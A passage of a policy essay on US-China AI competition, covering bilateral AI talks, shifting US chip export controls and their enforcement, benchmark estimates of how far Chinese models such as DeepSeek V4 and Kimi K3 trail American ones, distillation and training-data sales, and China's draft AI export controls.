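The second objection is that Beijing will use talks for its own advantage. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a Chinese diplomatic campaign on AI governance that included a United Nations meeting in May. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) opposes arms control altogether because AI could amplify a state's power. Simon and Wagner reply that an American withdrawal would leave China and others to set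 the norms. They would also make each project conditional on reciprocal access, so Americans could leave if China did not reciprocate. Beijing surely wants an advantage from talks, as Washington does. That is a serious problem for a treaty that limits what the United States may build, but a small one for an exchange of safety warnings.

The third objection is that a Chinese lead would itself be dangerous. Goldstein and Salib start from the military fear, and their joint laboratory is meant to ensure that neither country leads. An official who wants the largest possible lead would see that parity as a defeat.

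In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and compared the models with the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that American carriers bought and later had to remove at public expense. The committee sees the models' openness as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, whereas Simon saw DeepSeek's openness as a contribution to everyone. The comparison with Huawei is imperfect, since a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it without the supplier's help. It is harder to dismiss the committee's concern that ordinary tests may miss differences in how the models behave. In its first group of recommendations, the committee proposes building an American alternative, which the United States could do while also talking to China.

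### The talks of 2026

Both governments have since taken some steps towards cooperation. Fear of catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Xi came to Washington in late September. Axios reported that month, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the United States had then announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The channel resembles the limited cooperation that Singer recommends. It doesn't require either country to slow down, and it falls far short of a joint laboratory.

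Trump and Xi discussed AI again in November, in Shenzhen. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, from December 2026, Trump said that the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without saying what these were, while the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reported in November, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that no written statement released after the talks contained that commitment. Without a text, each government can decide for itself what it promised, including whether an officer must approve every strike or only switch the system on.

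## What has happened to the controls and to Chinese AI since?

The Trump administration loosened the chip controls several times after DeepSeek's release, then tightened them sharply in November 2026. Trade bargaining and company lobbying seem to have influenced these changes more than the argument that the controls were failing.

### What drove US policy

In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the worldwide diffusion rule of that January. The announcement came amid protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule mostly added licensing for countries other than China, so dropping it was hardly a judgment on whether to contain China.

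In April 2025 the administration banned the sale of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China after the H800 ban. It reversed the ban in July and issued licences in August, once Nvidia had agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) criticises the lack of clarity about whether such moves were meant to help in trade talks, raise money or protect the American lead. The April ban came three months after R1, so officials had evidently not concluded from DeepSeek that chip controls were useless.

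The clearest case of bargaining is the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The rule took effect on 29 September 2025, and ten days later China announced new export controls on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the United States suspended its rule for a year in exchange for China suspending those controls, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The rule probably harmed China, since China gave something up to have it suspended.

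In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, for a 25% fee. The following month BIS stopped presuming that it would deny applications to export such chips and began reviewing them case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exporters must certify that US supply is sufficient, an independent laboratory must test every shipment, and the buyer must prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips.

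This decision comes closest to what critics of the controls wanted. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* presents conditional sales as a different approach after three years of controls that had promoted Chinese self-reliance. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, similarly argued that tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American compute. The backfire argument may have had some influence, but its best-known advocate had a commercial interest in selling the chips.

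### The enforcement dispute of 2026

By 2026 the argument in Washington had shifted from which chips to sell to whether anyone was enforcing the limits. On 31 May, BIS issued guidance that exporters still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country. The requirement dated from 2023, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that it had stayed in force when BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule. Some companies may have assumed otherwise. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200, through subsidiaries in places like Malaysia.

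The dispute reached a crisis over Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it spent months delaying Megaspeed's addition to the Entity List despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Bessent. Huang resigned in November amid allegations about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. On 23 November the department listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations.

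Four days earlier, a new rule on renting chips remotely had taken effect. Chinese developers had been able to use restricted chips by paying for time in data centres abroad. BIS (2026) acknowledged that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which suggests they did not trust the bureau to do it. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre they know will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 of them, a little over a third of the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies.

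The November rule does follow from evidence that the controls were leaking, but the administration concluded, as RAND had in 2025, that the gaps needed closing. Politics probably mattered too. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense oversight by Congress, which the Democrats had just won.

### How far behind Chinese models are

DeepSeek's next major model took longer than people expected. The National Interest's *Dynamic Precision Export Control* blames American export rules and supply constraints for slowing DeepSeek's work on R2, the planned successor to R1, and says Beijing worsened the delay by steering Chinese companies towards Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek V4 arrived in the spring of 2026. In the most careful measurement of it, the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), put V4 about eight months behind the best American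 models.

CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

It then converts ability into a score on which each 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4's odds on any given task. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. The figure in months comes from comparing V4 with earlier American models. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

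DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with models released only two months earlier. The choice of tests explains much of the difference:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of three competitions) | 96 | 98 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90 | 96 |
| FrontierScience (expert-level science) | 74 | 79 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 74 | 81 |
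| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46 | 79 |
| PortBench (moving software to another programming language, not public) | 44 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32 | 71 |

The gap between these models is two percentage points in mathematics but averages 35 points on the last three tests. V4 may do worse on those three because DeepSeek had never seen them and could not prepare, or because they are harder and leave more room for a stronger model to score higher. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it isn't disinterested. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond.

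In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models cost more than American ones and performed worse. V4, however, was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest American equivalent, on five of seven tests.

Other Chinese companies had caught up with DeepSeek by then. In November 2025 CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models. In June 2026 Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 topped a ranking for agentic coding, in which a model does programming tasks on its own. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the performance gap between the two countries' models shrank to 6% that month, from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year.

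Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights later that month. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up and that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate that it was six to eight months behind (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*). Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the US lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks.

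That was too generous to K3. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind and guessed six, adding that a month now covers more progress than it used to. A week after the release, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI tested K3's hacking ability. In one test in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models had to exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The most serious result was running code of the model's own choosing, which the best American models achieved on an average of 20 flaws and K3 on none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. These results are preliminary and cover only hacking, which may be a particular weakness of K3.

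Estimates of China's lag in AI ranged widely in the autumn. A September report by Mozilla put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap with the US at about 3%, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

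In December, Qi Ruifeng (祁, 2026), who runs an AI business in China, asked in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* why American models had pulled ahead again. Qi had noticed that no Chinese model was left in the top ten of an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. But Artificial Analysis had revised the index in late October, adding harder reasoning, real software engineering and more unpublished tests, and the same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the old version. Qi thinks the new tests are fairer because they measure work that matters. If Qi is right, much of the gap that seemed to open in the autumn already existed in the summer.

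Most of the 2026 estimates that give the lag in months put it between four and nine. R1 came out four months after the first version of o1, so it's hard to find a clear trend. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports, however, that Britain's AI Security Institute found the lag for open-weight models generally had shrunk to four to seven months, from six to ten at the start of 2025. Defenders of the controls had predicted that the effects of a chip shortage would appear over time. Ahmed's warning fits that prediction, but he blames a crackdown on distillation and the immaturity of Chinese chip technology as well as the export controls, so a widening gap would not by itself show that the controls had caused it.

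### How much compute China has

The immediate purpose of chip controls is to limit compute, so capability scores are an indirect way to judge them. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, estimated the ratio of total AI compute installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese companies, at home or abroad, under two policies. In the "transactional" case, Trump lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. In the strict case, Washington stops smuggling and unlicensed renting and withdraws the H200 licences.

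| Policy | US lead in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

These projections depend on guesses about Chinese factories that nobody can check yet, but they put numbers on the old dispute about whether controls backfire. Strict controls give the United States a bigger lead in every column. But if strict controls cause Chinese chipmaking to grow fast, because Chinese companies have nowhere else to buy, the lead in 2030 is fivefold, the same as under the transactional policy with slow growth. In that case, strict controls would have given the United States a larger lead for only a few years.

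Whether controls have that effect on Chinese factories is disputed. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that defends the controls, notes that Beijing has been funding its chip industry since 2014, long before the controls began. Losing access to Nvidia may still have made Chinese companies try harder, but R2's trouble suggests that at least some of them moved to Huawei's chips under pressure from Beijing.

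Charles Wessner was more sceptical in a September paper for CSIS. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China's progress but can't secure lasting American leadership, and he wants the government to combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, an earlier CSIS commentary he co-wrote, took a similar line. It accepted the security case for keeping the most advanced chip technology from China, but observed that China had responded with an all-out effort to end its dependence on foreign suppliers.

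Rhodium Group and Wessner agree that controls can hold China back for a time, and both see Chinese chipmaking as the main threat to the policy. They disagree about how much a delay matters. Rhodium Group says this depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If the first country to automate that work completely gains a decisive lead, a few years of extra compute could matter more than anything that happens in 2030, and Wessner's objection is much weaker. If the gains come gradually, he is probably right that investment matters more. Rhodium Group doesn't settle this, and expects Washington to continue without clearly choosing between the two policies, partly for fear of Chinese retaliation.

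### What Chinese developers get from American companies

A Chinese company can also make up for scarce chips by using what American companies have already built. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States through means such as smuggled compute, distillation, purchased training environments and espionage. They want to know how far behind China would be if American companies slowed down, because a country that is partly copying would slow down too.

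They consider distillation especially important because it plausibly contributes a lot and American companies could do something about it. The evidence that it matters is mostly indirect. thezvi thinks K3 is "somewhat distilled" and probably does better on benchmarks than in practice. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so weak at hacking, perhaps because the public versions of the leading American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so anyone training on their answers would get few good examples. But Moonshot may also have spent less effort on hacking. We can't tell from either observation how much worse K3 would have been without American outputs.

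The trade in training data is easier to document. AI companies once collected most of their data from the internet, but now pay specialist firms to build it. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, reports that Chinese laboratories are buying American-built data and using it to train their models, while policymakers concentrate on chips and ignore the data providers. He thinks the government could stop the sales under existing law. If he is right, American companies have been legally selling China one of the two main ingredients of a model while the government restricted the other, chips. It is harder to establish how much the data improved any particular Chinese model.

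Prominent American developers are also building products on Chinese open-weight models, according to Hsiao (2026) in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. Dagher notes that after K3's release, the White House began considering a ban on business use of Chinese models.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the policy's focus on hardware is out of date, even apart from smuggling. Distillation and data sales partly support this view. But American companies are now trying to stop their capabilities from spreading this way, and Qi expects this to make Chinese developers rely more on their own compute, data and training methods. A chip shortage would then hurt them more than it did when they could copy those capabilities.

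### China's own export controls

Critics of export controls also warn that other countries will copy them. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries published a draft that would restrict or ban exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that China would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for uses such as defence. China could also restrict exports of models that have at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. The draft doesn't name any models, but Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both over the parameter threshold.

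The commerce ministry said it wanted to protect national security, prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said the move could be seen as a response to Western requirements on AI and other key technologies. The US Commerce Department had set a precedent in June when it asked Anthropic to bar foreigners from using two of its most powerful models, though it later lifted the restriction.

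This supports the warning only weakly. The ministries were adding to China's existing catalogue of controlled technologies, and a government has little reason to restrict exports of AI models until its companies make ones worth restricting. The rare-earth controls of 2025 are better evidence that American restrictions provoke Chinese ones, since China announced them days after the Affiliates Rule took effect and suspended them when the United States suspended the rule.

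If the ministries adopt the draft and apply it to published weights, Moonshot might need permission to release its next large model as openly as it released K3. That would ease Congress's worry about American businesses depending on Chinese models and end some of the openness Simon praised in DeepSeek.
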